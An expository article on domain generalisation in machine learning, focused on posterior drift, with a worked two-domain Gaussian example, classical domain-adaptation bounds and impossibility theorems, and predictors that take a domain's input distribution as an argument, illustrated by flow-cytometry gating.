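# Domain generalisation when the labelling rule changes between domains: theory and evidence

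## What can change between domains, and why it matters

In domain generalisation, a learning algorithm receives several labelled datasets, each from a different source, and has to produce a predictor that works on data from a new source, for which there are no labels. A source, called a domain, might be a patient, a hospital, a camera or a person who writes product reviews.

Ordinary supervised learning has a single source. There is an input X (an image, a sentence, a list of measurements) and a label Y, and one probability distribution, P(X,Y), generates every pair of the two, during training and afterwards. A predictor is a function f from inputs to labels. Its risk is its expected error on a fresh pair, which for classification is

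R(f) = P( f(X) ≠ Y ).

P(X,Y) is unknown, so the algorithm picks the function with the lowest average error on the training sample. This is called empirical risk minimisation. With unlimited data and no restriction on f, the best function gives each input x its most probable label. Some error may remain even then, because the same input can occur with different labels. This remaining error is the Bayes risk, the lowest error any predictor can reach with the information it receives.

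The guarantee no longer holds when the test data come from a different distribution, and accuracy can drop severely. The survey *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a classifier was trained to recognise people in images from one collection, Caltech101. Its accuracy was 99.6% on other images from Caltech101 but 11.8% on images from another collection, LabelMe.

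To see what has gone wrong in such a case, it helps to split the joint distribution into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X).

The input distribution, P(X), describes how often each input occurs, regardless of its label. The labelling rule, P(Y|X), gives the probability of each label for a given input. Many papers call these the marginal and the posterior. A domain is a joint distribution over inputs and labels, so two domains can differ in either factor or in both. If only P(X) differs, each input has the same most probable label in every domain, so a function that predicts this label in one domain also does so in the others. If P(Y|X) differs, the most probable label for an input may differ between domains, but a fixed predictor f(x), which takes only the input, has to give the same answer in all of them.

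Domain adaptation is a related problem in which the aim is to do well on one known target domain. In domain generalisation, the test domain is unknown during training. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, point out that the available data can be identical in the two problems, namely labelled samples from several sources and an unlabelled sample from the target. Adaptation is measured by the error on that fixed target, while generalisation is measured by the expected error on a new domain drawn at random from a distribution over domains (the meta-distribution). A practical difference is that most adaptation methods have to be retrained for every new target.

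Zhou and colleagues define domain generalisation more strictly. In their comparison of learning problems, a domain generalisation method has no access to the target's input distribution. Blanchard and colleagues allow the predictor to use unlabelled test inputs that arrive after training. This difference determines whether a predictor may use a new patient's whole blood sample before it labels any of the cells.

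### Three kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, P(X) differs between domains and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, photographs and pencil sketches look very different, but a picture of a giraffe is labelled "giraffe" in both domains. PACS, a standard benchmark, consists of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object.

Label shift is a change in how common each label is, P(Y), while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(X|Y), stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give a medical example in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. In August, a hospital trains a classifier on the past year's chest X-rays, in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January, the classifier flags 5% of patients. Infected lungs look the same as they did in August, but many more patients have them. The label shift assumption suits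 problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. Label shift also changes the labelling rule, P(Y|X), because a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia during an outbreak than before it.

Posterior drift means that P(Y|X) differs between domains. The clearest cases come from human judgement. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) cite a sentence from a dataset on attitudes to age: "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life." Of five annotators, two called it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. If each annotator is a domain, the same input has three different labels across the five domains. Similarly, one reviewer gives five stars with the comment "good, does the job" and another gives three with the same comment.

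Under this broad definition, label shift usually involves posterior drift, and several kinds of shift can occur at once. Terminology also varies, and some authors prefer "concept shift" or "concept drift". *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) defines concept drift as a change in P(Y|X) even when P(X) stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) lists conditional shift and concept shift as separate categories.

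Zhu and colleagues use a narrower formal definition. Suppose a certain message has a 95% probability of being spam in one person's mailbox and 70% in another's. The labelling rule has changed, but "spam" is still the best guess in both, so a classifier can ignore the difference without losing accuracy. Their definition therefore concerns changes in the best label. It uses domain metadata, meaning anything known about a domain without its labels, and sets two conditions. First, given the input and the metadata, the most probable label must always lead the runner-up by at least some margin γ. Second, for two pieces of metadata drawn at random for the same input, the best labels must differ with probability at least ε.

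### Two domains on a line

We can calculate the harm in a small example with two equally likely domains, one with centre a = −1 and the other with centre a = +1. In each domain, X is normal with mean a and variance 1, and Y is 1 if X > a and 0 otherwise. The domains could be two laboratory instruments, one that reads a unit too low and one that reads a unit too high, where a sample counts as positive if its reading is above the instrument's own midpoint.

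The label is 0 in both domains when x is below −1, and 1 in both when x is above +1. Between −1 and +1, the label is 1 in the domain centred on −1 and 0 in the domain centred on +1.

Start with the simplest fixed predictor, a threshold t, which predicts 1 when x exceeds t. In a domain with centre a, it errs exactly when X falls between a and t. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. For t between −1 and +1, the error is Φ(t+1) − ½ in the domain at −1 and ½ − Φ(t−1) in the domain at +1. The average of the two is

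½ [ Φ(t+1) − Φ(t−1) ].

This is half the probability that a standard normal variable lands in a window of width 2 around t. That probability is highest when the window is centred at zero, so the compromise t = 0 is the worst threshold in the range, where the error is ½ (0.841 − 0.159) = 34.1%. The error falls as t moves towards either centre and reaches ½ (0.977 − 0.500) = 23.9% at t = −1 or t = +1. Beyond those points it rises again, because the threshold then moves away from both centres. The best single threshold is therefore perfect in one domain and wrong on 47.7% of cases in the other, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

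A fixed predictor can have any shape, though, and a threshold is only one of them. As Zhu and colleagues show, the best fixed predictor of all gives each input its most probable label in the "average" domain, the mixture of all the domains. Here the mixture is easy to work out. By Bayes' rule, an input x comes from the domain at +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), which is above one half when x is positive and below it when x is negative. That settles the disputed strip:

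- For x between −1 and 0, the domain at −1 is the likelier source. There x lies above the centre, so the best prediction is 1.
- For x between 0 and +1, the domain at +1 is the likelier source. There x lies below the centre, so the best prediction is 0.

Together with 0 below −1 and 1 above +1, this gives a predictor that switches its answer three times. In the domain at −1, it errs only when X falls between 0 and 1, which is one to two standard deviations above the mean and has probability Φ(2) − Φ(1) = 0.977 − 0.841 = 13.6%. By symmetry, the error rate is the same in the other domain, so the average is also 13.6%. This is the Bayes risk for fixed predictors. More training data or a larger model cannot lower it, even though the input completely determines the label within each domain.

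If the predictor takes the domain's input distribution P as a second argument, it can use the rule "is x above the mean of P?", which makes no errors in either domain. This requires no labels from the new domain, only enough unlabelled inputs to estimate the mean. With 100 such inputs, the error on a new input is about 3%, and with 10,000 it is about 0.3%.

The covariate-shift version of the example keeps the same two input distributions and changes only the labels, so that Y = 1 when X exceeds 0 in both domains. A threshold at zero is then correct in both, and knowing the domain does not improve it. The threshold at the domain's mean, which was perfect before, now mislabels every input between zero and that mean.

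| Predictor | Average error when Y = 1 above the domain's centre | Average error when Y = 1 above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0 | 34.1% | 0% |
| Threshold at −1 or +1 | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Zigzag (best fixed predictor under posterior drift) | 13.6% | 47.7% |
| Is x above this domain's mean? | 0% | 34.1% |

The two versions have the same inputs, so only the labels in the training domains can distinguish them. Measurements of shift that use only the inputs have the same limit. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, measured how easily a simple classifier can tell motion datasets apart. When the same people wore the phone on a different part of the body, the average separability was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a large shift in P(X), but the score gives no information about P(Y|X).

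### Sorting blood cells for a new patient

The problem that started the field resembles the two-centre version of the example. Flow cytometry is a laboratory technique that measures several physical and chemical attributes of each cell in a blood sample. Each patient's result is a cloud of points, one per cell, with one dimension per attribute. Before a pathologist can use the cloud, somebody has to separate the relevant cells from the rest. In diagnosing leukaemia, for example, the relevant cells are the lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, and the others may interfere with the analysis.

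Laboratories do this by hand, in a process called gating. An expert views the cloud as a series of two-dimensional scatter plots and draws a line or polygon on each to cut away some of the unwanted cells. The work takes experience and repeated refinement, and a modern clinical laboratory sees dozens of cases a day. The laboratory also keeps gated records of past patients, who can serve as labelled training domains. A new patient is then an unlabelled test domain.

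Blanchard, Lee and Scott built the problem statement of their 2011 paper, *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, around this task. The clouds differ between patients for biological and technical reasons. In their data from 35 healthy patients, lymphocytes made up anywhere from 10% to 40% of the cells. In every patient, lymphocytes tend to be low on an attribute called side-scatter and high on the marker CD45, but where "low" ends depends on where the rest of the cloud lies. The expert looks at the patient's whole cloud of cells before drawing the boundary, much as the perfect rule in the example first needs the domain's mean.

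Blanchard and colleagues noticed that if an expert can label cells from the unlabelled cloud alone, the labelling rule must be a function of the input distribution. The two-domain example meets this condition, because the centre that determines the labels is also the mean of the inputs. Real data may meet it only in part. In the worst case, the labelling rule is unrelated to the input distribution. Blanchard and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a method of this kind then does no better than pooled training, which merges all the domains and fits one fixed predictor.

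### How the second argument was lost

The goal in the 2011 paper was therefore a predictor f(P, x) that takes the input distribution as well as the input. The paper allowed both P(X) and P(Y|X) to change in the test domain, and used the term "learning marginal predictors". Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013) introduced the name domain generalisation in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*.

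Muandet and colleagues kept the notation f(P, x) but described the same gating problem as covariate shift, on the grounds that a cell's type is a stable function of its chemical attributes. That is reasonable for the attributes themselves but less safe for the measured readings, since technical variation can give the same reading to different cells in different patients. Their method looks for a transformation of the inputs that makes the domains' input distributions as similar as possible and preserves the relation between input and label. These two aims can be compatible when the labelling rule is stable. They conflict in the two-domain example, where the absolute value |x| has exactly the same distribution in both domains but a predictor that receives only |x| is wrong half of the time.

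By 2021, the usual definition of domain generalisation no longer included the distribution as an argument of the model. Zhou and colleagues define the goal as a model that maps inputs to labels. They describe the 2011 paper's motivation as a search for representations that are invariant to the input distribution, which is close to the opposite of what that paper proposed. Another survey, *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021), also defines the goal as a function of the input alone, but its theory section presents the 2011 analysis with the distribution as an argument.

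Zhu and colleagues attribute the change largely to the datasets. After 2011 most research moved to computer vision, where a single classifier can often do well in every domain, so the extra argument, P(X), seemed unnecessary. It is also impractical for a system that must make a prediction on the first input from a new domain, because the system has no sample from which to estimate P(X). A cytometry laboratory can estimate it because the whole sample arrives at once.

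A few methods since 2021 use domain information again, but a fixed predictor is still standard. Napoli and Borin, who ran more than 410,000 experiments with thirteen training objectives in 2026, formally define their goal as a function from inputs to labels. The theory paper *Rural Readiness* (2026) makes no explicit assumption about how similar the new domain is to the old ones, but its goal is still one "universal classifier". It compares that classifier with the set of fixed predictors whose error is below a chosen tolerance on every training domain. If the two domains in the example are the training domains, that set is empty for any tolerance under 13.6%.

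## Theory: what classical bounds assume about the labelling rule

Learning theory justifies ordinary training with generalisation bounds, inequalities that limit how far a predictor's true error can exceed its error on the training sample. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give a standard version for two-class problems. Suppose the m training pairs are independent draws from one distribution P(X,Y), and the algorithm picks its predictor from a class H of functions. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function h in H satisfies

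R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (4/m) · [ V ln(2em/V) + ln(4/δ) ] ).

Here R(h) is the true error, R̂(h) is the fraction of the training sample that h gets wrong, and e is the base of the natural logarithm. V is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that the functions in H can label in every possible way. For the thresholds of the two-domain example, V is 1, because they can give one point either label but cannot label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. With δ = 5%, the gap is at most 7.8 percentage points for 10,000 training pairs and 0.9 for a million. Apart from the logarithm, this bound shrinks as 1/√m.

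This rate comes from counting a function's errors on a sample. If we fix the function before seeing any data, its errors behave like heads in m tosses of a biased coin, and the observed proportion typically differs from the true one by about 1/√m. But the algorithm chooses its function after seeing the data, so it may choose one that did well by luck. The term with V accounts for this by making the bound hold for every function in H at once.

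A single labelling rule enters the argument in three places:

- All the training labels follow the same P(Y|X), so the training errors are repeated measurements of one quantity.
- R(h) is the error under that same P(Y|X), so the test labels must follow it too.
- The functions in H take only x, so training can at best approach the best fixed predictor in H for this one rule.

Classical bounds still hold for pooled training data if each pair comes from a freshly drawn domain, because the pairs are then independent draws from the mixture of the domains. For a threshold trained on such data in the two-domain example, the bound would correctly guarantee an average error close to 23.9%, but it would not show that all the errors fall in one domain. Real training sets, however, contain many pairs from each domain. A thousand more cells from the same patient provide little information about the next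 patient, so the number of domains matters as well as the number of pairs.

### Reweighting the source data

The simplest correction for a change of distribution is importance weighting. Suppose there are labelled data from a source domain S and unlabelled inputs from a target domain T, with input densities p_S(x) and p_T(x). Write e_T(x) for the probability, in the target domain, that the label of x differs from f(x), and e_S(x) for the same probability in the source domain. The target error is

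R_T(f) = ∫ p_T(x) e_T(x) dx = ∫ p_S(x) · [ p_T(x)/p_S(x) ] · e_T(x) dx.

The second step only multiplies and divides by p_S(x), which is allowed if the source covers every region where target inputs occur. Under covariate shift the labelling rule is the same in both domains, so e_T(x) = e_S(x) and

R_T(f) = E_S[ w(X) · 1{f(X) ≠ Y} ], with w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x).

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when f makes an error and 0 otherwise. The target error is therefore a weighted average of source errors, and the weights depend only on inputs, so estimating it requires no target labels.

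If the domain centred on −1 is the source and the domain centred on +1 is the target, the weight is w(x) = e^(2x), so a source example at +1 counts about 7.4 times and one at −1 about 0.14 times. Such uneven weights reduce the effective sample size even when the labelling rule is stable. The average squared weight is e⁴, or about 55, so by the usual rule of thumb 10,000 source examples are only as informative as about 180 target examples.

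Under posterior drift, the step that replaces e_T(x) with e_S(x) is wrong, and the weighted average estimates the error on target inputs labelled by the source rule. In the example, a threshold at −1 fits every source label, so it has zero error under any weights, and both weighted and unweighted training select it. Even with perfect weights and unlimited source data, this threshold mislabels every target input between −1 and +1, which is 47.7% of target inputs.

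The correct weight would compare the joint distributions:

p_T(x,y)/p_S(x,y) = w(x) · P_T(y|x)/P_S(y|x).

The second factor depends on target labels, and in this example even knowing it would not help. Between −1 and +1, every target label is 0 and every source label is 1, so no source example there has the correct label to weight up.

### Two bounds that allow the labelling rule to change

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, do not assume that the two domains share a labelling rule. They define a domain as an input distribution D together with a labelling function f(x), the probability that the label of x is 1. Writing ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the source and target errors of a predictor h, their first bound is

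ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(D_S, D_T) + min{ E_S|f_S(X) − f_T(X)|, E_T|f_S(X) − f_T(X)| }.

The term d₁ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains assign to the same set of inputs. The last term is the average difference between the two labelling functions over source inputs or target inputs, whichever is smaller. We can derive the bound by changing the labelling rule first and then the inputs. Relabelling the source inputs with the target's rule changes the error of h by at most the average labelling difference. Replacing the source inputs with target inputs then changes it by at most d₁.

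Ben-David and colleagues expected the labelling difference to be small in practice. One of their examples is a spam filter for a new user, since users generally agree on what is spam. They therefore concentrated on d₁, but it cannot be estimated reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it includes differences on sets irrelevant to the predictors in H.

Their second bound replaces d₁ with the HΔH divergence. Each pair of functions in H disagrees on some set of inputs, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to one of these sets. For thresholds, the sets are intervals, because two thresholds disagree only on the inputs between them. If H has a finite VC dimension, unlabelled samples are enough to estimate the divergence. In practice, researchers approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from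 target inputs.

The other new term is the joint error λ. Let h* be the function in H with the smallest sum of source and target error, and let λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) be that sum. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ,

plus a sampling term if the divergence is an estimate. The proof takes three steps, where ε(h, h*) is the probability that h and h* disagree:

1. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*), because whenever h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree.
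2. ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH, by the definition of the divergence.
3. ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*), because when h and h* disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

The second step involves no labels. The target labels enter only through ε_T(h*), which is part of λ.

For thresholds in the two-domain example, we can compute every term. The half-line above zero is the set whose probability differs most, at 0.841 in one domain and 0.159 in the other. Half the divergence is therefore 0.683, and d₁ is 1.37. The best joint threshold is at −1 or +1, which gives λ = 0.477. The table shows the bounds for the threshold that is perfect on the source, both in this example and in its covariate-shift version, where Y = 1 above zero in both domains.

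| Quantity | Y = 1 above the domain's centre | Y = 1 above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0 | 0 |
| Half the HΔH divergence | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| Joint error λ | 0.477 | 0 |
| Second bound on target error | 1.16 | 0.683 |
| Labelling difference | 0.477 | 0 |
| First bound on target error | 1.84 | 1.37 |
| Actual target error | 0.477 | 0 |

Both bounds are uninformative under posterior drift because no error rate can exceed 1. The second bound is also loose in the covariate-shift version, at 68.3% for a predictor that makes no errors. The two versions have the same inputs and source error, and in the second bound they differ only in λ, which can't be calculated without target labels.

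Enlarging the function class does not solve the problem. If H contains every function of x, the best joint predictor is the zigzag from the first section, and λ falls to 27.2%. This is twice the Bayes risk of 13.6% for fixed predictors because λ adds the two errors that the Bayes risk averages. The bound becomes 0.95, which is still close to useless, and a predictor that fits the source perfectly can be wrong on 47.7% of target inputs. The error-free rule compares x with the domain's mean, so it is not a function of x alone and H cannot contain it. Posterior drift therefore adds a penalty to the bound that no choice of h in H can remove.

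Many later bounds have the same gap. About two-thirds of the entries in the overview by Redko and colleagues contain a term that cannot be estimated from the available data. A few target labels would help. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training on a mixture of target and source error, with weight α on the target error. The mixed error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d_HΔH + λ), which shrinks to zero as α approaches 1. Domain generalisation provides no target labels, so α must be 0.

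### Why covariate shift alone is not enough

These bounds apply to any predictor, however it was trained, so they do not rule out an algorithm that avoids the penalties. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) show that no algorithm can avoid them in the worst case. They consider learners that receive labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, and ask which of three assumptions guarantee success: covariate shift, a small HΔH divergence and a small λ.

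Their first construction shows that covariate shift and a small divergence do not suffice. Suppose 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line are numbered from left to right. The odd-numbered points form the source and all have label 0, while the even-numbered points form the target and all have label 1. No input occurs in both domains, so a single labelling function describes both and covariate shift holds. Because the points alternate, any interval contains nearly equal shares of the two domains, and half the HΔH divergence for thresholds is 0.001. Yet a threshold that fits the source perfectly is wrong on at least 99.9% of the target. The second bound is exactly 1, close to the actual target error, and the joint error λ accounts for 0.999 of it.

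We can extend this to every learner by comparing two targets that have the same even-numbered points, all labelled 1 in one target and all labelled 0 in the other. The learner receives identical data in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart. Any prediction that is right for one target is wrong for the other, so the learner's two error rates add up to 1 and at least one is ½ or more. The formal theorem is that for every learner and every sample size, some labelling function gives a target error of at least ½ with probability at least ½.

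The second construction has a small λ and a large divergence. Source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and their labels are 1 except between 0.97 and 0.99, where they are 0. The thresholds in this example predict 1 below t and 0 above it. The best one for the source is t = 0.97, which errs only on the top 1% of inputs. The target inputs all lie in that top 1%. There are again two possibilities for their labels:

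- If the target labels are 1, as in the source, the source-trained threshold is wrong on every target input. Importance weighting concentrates on the relevant source examples and gets all of them right. λ is 2%.
- If the target labels are 0, the source-trained threshold is right on every target input, and importance weighting gets all of them wrong. λ is 1%.

The learner has the same data in both cases, but reweighting succeeds completely in one and fails completely in the other, depending on whether the labelling rule changed in a region that holds 1% of the source. The second case is posterior drift, but the theorem also holds without it. Ben-David and colleagues make both cases satisfy covariate shift by interleaving source and target points within the top 1%, as in the first construction. A small λ and covariate shift together are therefore not sufficient either.

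By the earlier upper bound, a small divergence and a small λ suffice, so adding covariate shift is redundant. Ben-David and colleagues call the assumption "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting. This conclusion is about constructed worst cases, in which neighbouring points can have opposite labels, whereas real labelling rules often vary smoothly. If the source covers the target and many examples share the same inputs, covariate shift does support reweighting. Ben-David and colleagues reply that when the set of possible inputs is much larger than the source and target samples, the same input rarely occurs in both samples. Almost any pattern of target labels is then consistent with covariate shift.

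Allowing the learner to refuse difficult cases does not remove the dependence on λ. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023), a learner tests the unlabelled target inputs and may decline to give a predictor, but it must accept, with high probability, when the source and target inputs have the same distribution. Suppose they do, and compare a target that has the source's labels with one that has them all reversed. In the first case, the learner must accept and return a predictor with a small error. It receives the same data in the second case, so it accepts again and returns a predictor that is wrong on almost every target input. In this second case λ equals 1, because every function errs on each input in exactly one of the two domains. Klivans and colleagues conclude that no such learner can guarantee an error much below λ. Their own algorithms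 guarantee an error of at most a constant multiple of λ plus a small tolerance. They describe the reversed-label case as contrived, since the source carries no useful information about the target, but it is an extreme case of posterior drift with an unchanged P(X), and no test on inputs can detect it.

### Aligning inputs can raise the target error

The second bound also inspired a family of algorithms that try to reduce the divergence between domains. They train a neural network to transform the inputs into a representation Z that has the same distribution in both domains, while also fitting the source labels. This makes the first two terms of the bound small, but Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that the third term can grow as a result.

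In their counterexample, source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A predictor that outputs 1 only between −½ and 3/2 is perfect in both domains. Shifting the source one unit to the right and the target one unit to the left aligns them perfectly, since both become uniform between 0 and 1. But the source label is now 1 in the upper half of the interval, and the target label is 1 in the lower half. At each point, any predictor that receives only the aligned input is wrong in exactly one of the two domains, so its two error rates add up to 1 and reducing the source error increases the target error.

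The original problem satisfied covariate shift, but the transformation created posterior drift. In the bound for interval predictors, half the divergence, which the algorithm could measure, fell from 1 to 0, while λ, which it could not measure, rose from 0 to 1. The total therefore did not change.

Zhao and colleagues propose a different bound, in which the distance between the labelling functions takes the place of λ:

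ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d(D_S, D_T) + min{ E_S|f_S(X) − f_T(X)|, E_T|f_S(X) − f_T(X)| }.

This resembles the first bound from 2010, but the divergence d depends on H and can be estimated from unlabelled samples. It uses sets on which two functions in H differ by more than some amount, and has no factor of 2. For thresholds in the two-domain example, d is 0.683, so the new bound is again 0.683 + 0.477 = 1.16. The new bound is easier to interpret because its last term depends only on the two domains, not on H. Estimating that term still requires target labels.

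Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the sum of the error rates in two domains where the proportion of each label differs. When the alignment is perfect, any predictor gives label 1 to the same share of inputs in both domains, so its two error rates must add up to at least the difference between the true shares. For two patients whose samples contain 10% and 40% lymphocytes, the extremes in the 2011 cytometry data, that difference is 30 percentage points. The general formula, which uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, gives a weaker bound of 4.6 points in this case.

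Their experiments used three digit-image datasets, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, which contain the ten digits in different proportions. They trained a domain-adversarial network, which learns features that a second network cannot use to distinguish source from target. In all four transfer tasks they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept rising. One would expect this from the lower bound, although other effects of long training could contribute.

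### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

The labelling-difference term is also ambiguous when the domains do not overlap. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the source's labelling function has no definite value at inputs that never occur in the source. In the counterexample above, Zhao and colleagues extend the two labelling rules along the line in a natural way and obtain a labelling difference of ½. The difference is 0 if we instead use the interval rule, which is correct in both domains, for both functions, and no data could show which value is right.

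Chen and Xia therefore compare labels at *paired* inputs. They use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move the source's input distribution onto the target's. The average cost is their measure of covariate shift, S_cov. The transport plan pairs each source input with one or more target inputs, usually nearby ones, and the average difference between the labels in these pairs is their measure of concept shift, S_cpt. For absolute error, and for a predictor h whose output changes by at most L per unit of x, their bound is

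ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + L · S_cov + S_cpt.

The lowest-cost plan may not be unique, but adding a small entropy term to the cost selects a single plan. In the two-domain example, moving every source input two units to the right produces the target distribution and pairs only inputs with equal labels, so the concept shift is zero. Another plan with the same cost leaves the overlapping part of the two distributions in place and moves only the rest, but it pairs inputs with different labels at least 54% of the time. How much of a change counts as posterior drift therefore depends partly on how one matches the inputs. The bound is still weak in this example, at 50% or more for any predictor, because it heavily penalises a steep change near the source's centre when S_cov is at least 2.

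On real data the bound can be more useful. Chen and Xia trained a small neural network on 60 enzyme families to predict the temperature at which an enzyme loses its structure, and tested it on 120 others. The estimated bounds were mostly just above the actual errors, and Chen and Xia attribute the poor transfer mainly to large differences in the labelling rule. On PACS the bound was much looser but followed the same trend as the test error. However, estimating S_cpt requires labelled target examples, so the method can explain a failure once labels are available but cannot predict one from inputs alone.

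*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) replaces the divergence between input distributions with one between the joint distributions P(X,Y). The joint divergence covers changes in the labelling rule directly, but it too depends on the target's labels.

Another response is to give up worst-case guarantees. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) assumes a known probability distribution over problems, each made up of a source input distribution, a target input distribution and a labelling function. The best learner gives each target input its most probable label given the data. The average remaining uncertainty about the target labels yields a lower bound on any learner's error. In the example with alternating points, if both labellings of the even-numbered points are equally likely, the best possible error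 is 50%. If almost all plausible problems give neighbouring points the same label, the task becomes easy. This approach allows the inputs to carry information about the labelling function, but it still assumes that the source and target in each problem share the same labelling function.

Recent theory for domain generalisation proper often makes that assumption too. In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) treat domains as random draws from a meta-distribution. One term in their bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of training domains. This term is larger when the domains' input distributions, after a neural network has transformed them, lie further from their average. They first allow each domain its own labelling function but then assume covariate shift, as does the 2024 bound by Gouk and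 colleagues that they build on.

Their measure of invariance depends on the assumption because it compares only input distributions. In the two-domain example, the transformation |x| aligns the inputs perfectly, so the penalty for differences between domains would be zero. The bound does not cover this case, because no single labelling function of |x| fits both domains.

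## Theory: predictors that take a distribution as an argument

The classical bounds apply to predictors that receive only the input x. The predictor f(P, x) of Blanchard and colleagues also receives the domain's input distribution P, and their 2021 paper gives the fullest account of its theory.

When P is set to a new domain's input distribution, f becomes an ordinary classifier for that domain. In the two-domain example, the error-free rule is f(P, x) = x minus the mean of P, predicting label 1 when this value is positive.

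### Domains as random draws

Data from old domains can help with a new one only if something connects them. Here the connection is the meta-distribution, written μ. Data arise in two stages:

1. Each training domain P_i(X,Y) is an independent draw from μ, and its sample size is an independent draw from a separate distribution.
2. The labelled points of domain i are independent draws from P_i(X,Y).

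The test domain is one more draw from μ, with its labels hidden. In the two-domain example, μ gives probability ½ to each centre. Jonathan Baxter had already used such a distribution over problems in work on "learning to learn", where the learner also receives some labels from the new problem.

Blanchard and colleagues added a weaker "agnostic" model in 2021. It treats each whole labelled sample as an independent draw from one distribution over samples, and assumes nothing about what happens inside a sample. It therefore covers cases where a cytometer's readings drift during a run, or where patients with unusual cells also provide more of them. The two-stage model is a special case. Some questions require its extra structure, because it gives each sample a true distribution that a larger sample would reveal, and the agnostic model does not.

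Both models require the domains to be independent and the test domain to come from the same source as the training domains. If all the training patients come from one laboratory and the new patient comes from another, the theory does not apply. If ten of twenty patients share a calibration error because a technician processed them together, the sample contains fewer than twenty independent draws.

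### Two ways to measure the error

A laboratory never sees a patient's input distribution P, only a finite set of cells. Write P̂ for the empirical distribution, which gives equal weight to each observed input, and ℓ for the loss, the penalty for a prediction. Suppose for simplicity that every sample has n points. The finite-sample risk is the expected average loss on a new sample:

R_n(f) = E[ (1/n) Σ_j ℓ( f(P̂, X_j), Y_j ) ].

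The points X_j to be labelled are the same ones that make up P̂, as in gating. The idealised risk uses the true input distribution:

R_∞(f) = E[ ℓ( f(P, X), Y ) ],

where the expectation covers both the draw of a domain from μ and the draw of a point from that domain. For a fixed f that is continuous in both arguments, R_n(f) approaches R_∞(f) as n grows, provided the loss is bounded and changes at a limited rate.

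R_n and R_∞ can be far apart when n is small. With n = 1, the sample contains only the input that needs a label, so f(P̂, x) depends only on x. In the two-domain example, the lowest possible R_1 is therefore 13.6%, the same as for the best fixed predictor, while the lowest possible R_∞ is zero.

### Reduction to ordinary supervised learning

We can write the idealised risk in a familiar form by splitting μ into a distribution over input distributions P(X) and, for each P(X), a distribution over labelling rules. Given P(X), the input and the labelling rule are drawn independently, so their order does not matter. We can draw P(X), then an input X from it, then a labelling rule that goes with P(X), and finally a label Y.

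This procedure defines one joint distribution, Q, over pairs of an extended input X̃ = (P, X) and a label Y. The idealised risk is

R_∞(f) = E_Q[ ℓ( f(X̃), Y ) ],

which is the risk of ordinary supervised learning with X̃ in place of X. Standard results carry over. Let η(P, x) be the probability that x has label 1 in a domain with input distribution P, averaged over all the labelling rules that go with P. The best classifier predicts 1 when η(P, x) exceeds ½. Any other classifier has an extra error equal to the average of |2η − 1| over the extended inputs where the two disagree, counted as zero elsewhere.

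In the two-domain example, η is always 0 or 1 because each input distribution comes with one deterministic labelling rule. If several rules go with the same P, η can lie between 0 and 1, which leaves some error. f is guaranteed to match the best classifier of every domain only if P(X) determines P(Y|X).

### What breaks

Given many independent draws from Q, the classical theory would apply unchanged. Real training data differ from such draws in four ways.

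- **Points from one domain are dependent.** Ten thousand cells from one patient give ten thousand extended inputs with the same P̂. They show how labels vary with x for that patient, but provide only one example of how the classifier should vary with P. Each extended input also contains all the patient's other cells, through P̂.
- **P is visible only through a sample.** The algorithm trains on (P̂, x), while Q generates (P, x).
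- **The input space now contains distributions.** A distribution is not a short list of numbers. The function class needs some notion of when two distributions are similar, and it must not be so flexible that it can memorise a separate rule for each training domain.
- **The number of domains limits learning.** Constants aside, 200,000 independent points give a statistical error of about 1/√200,000 = 0.002. The same number of points in 20 domains of 10,000 can leave an error of about 1/√20 = 0.22, a hundred times as much.

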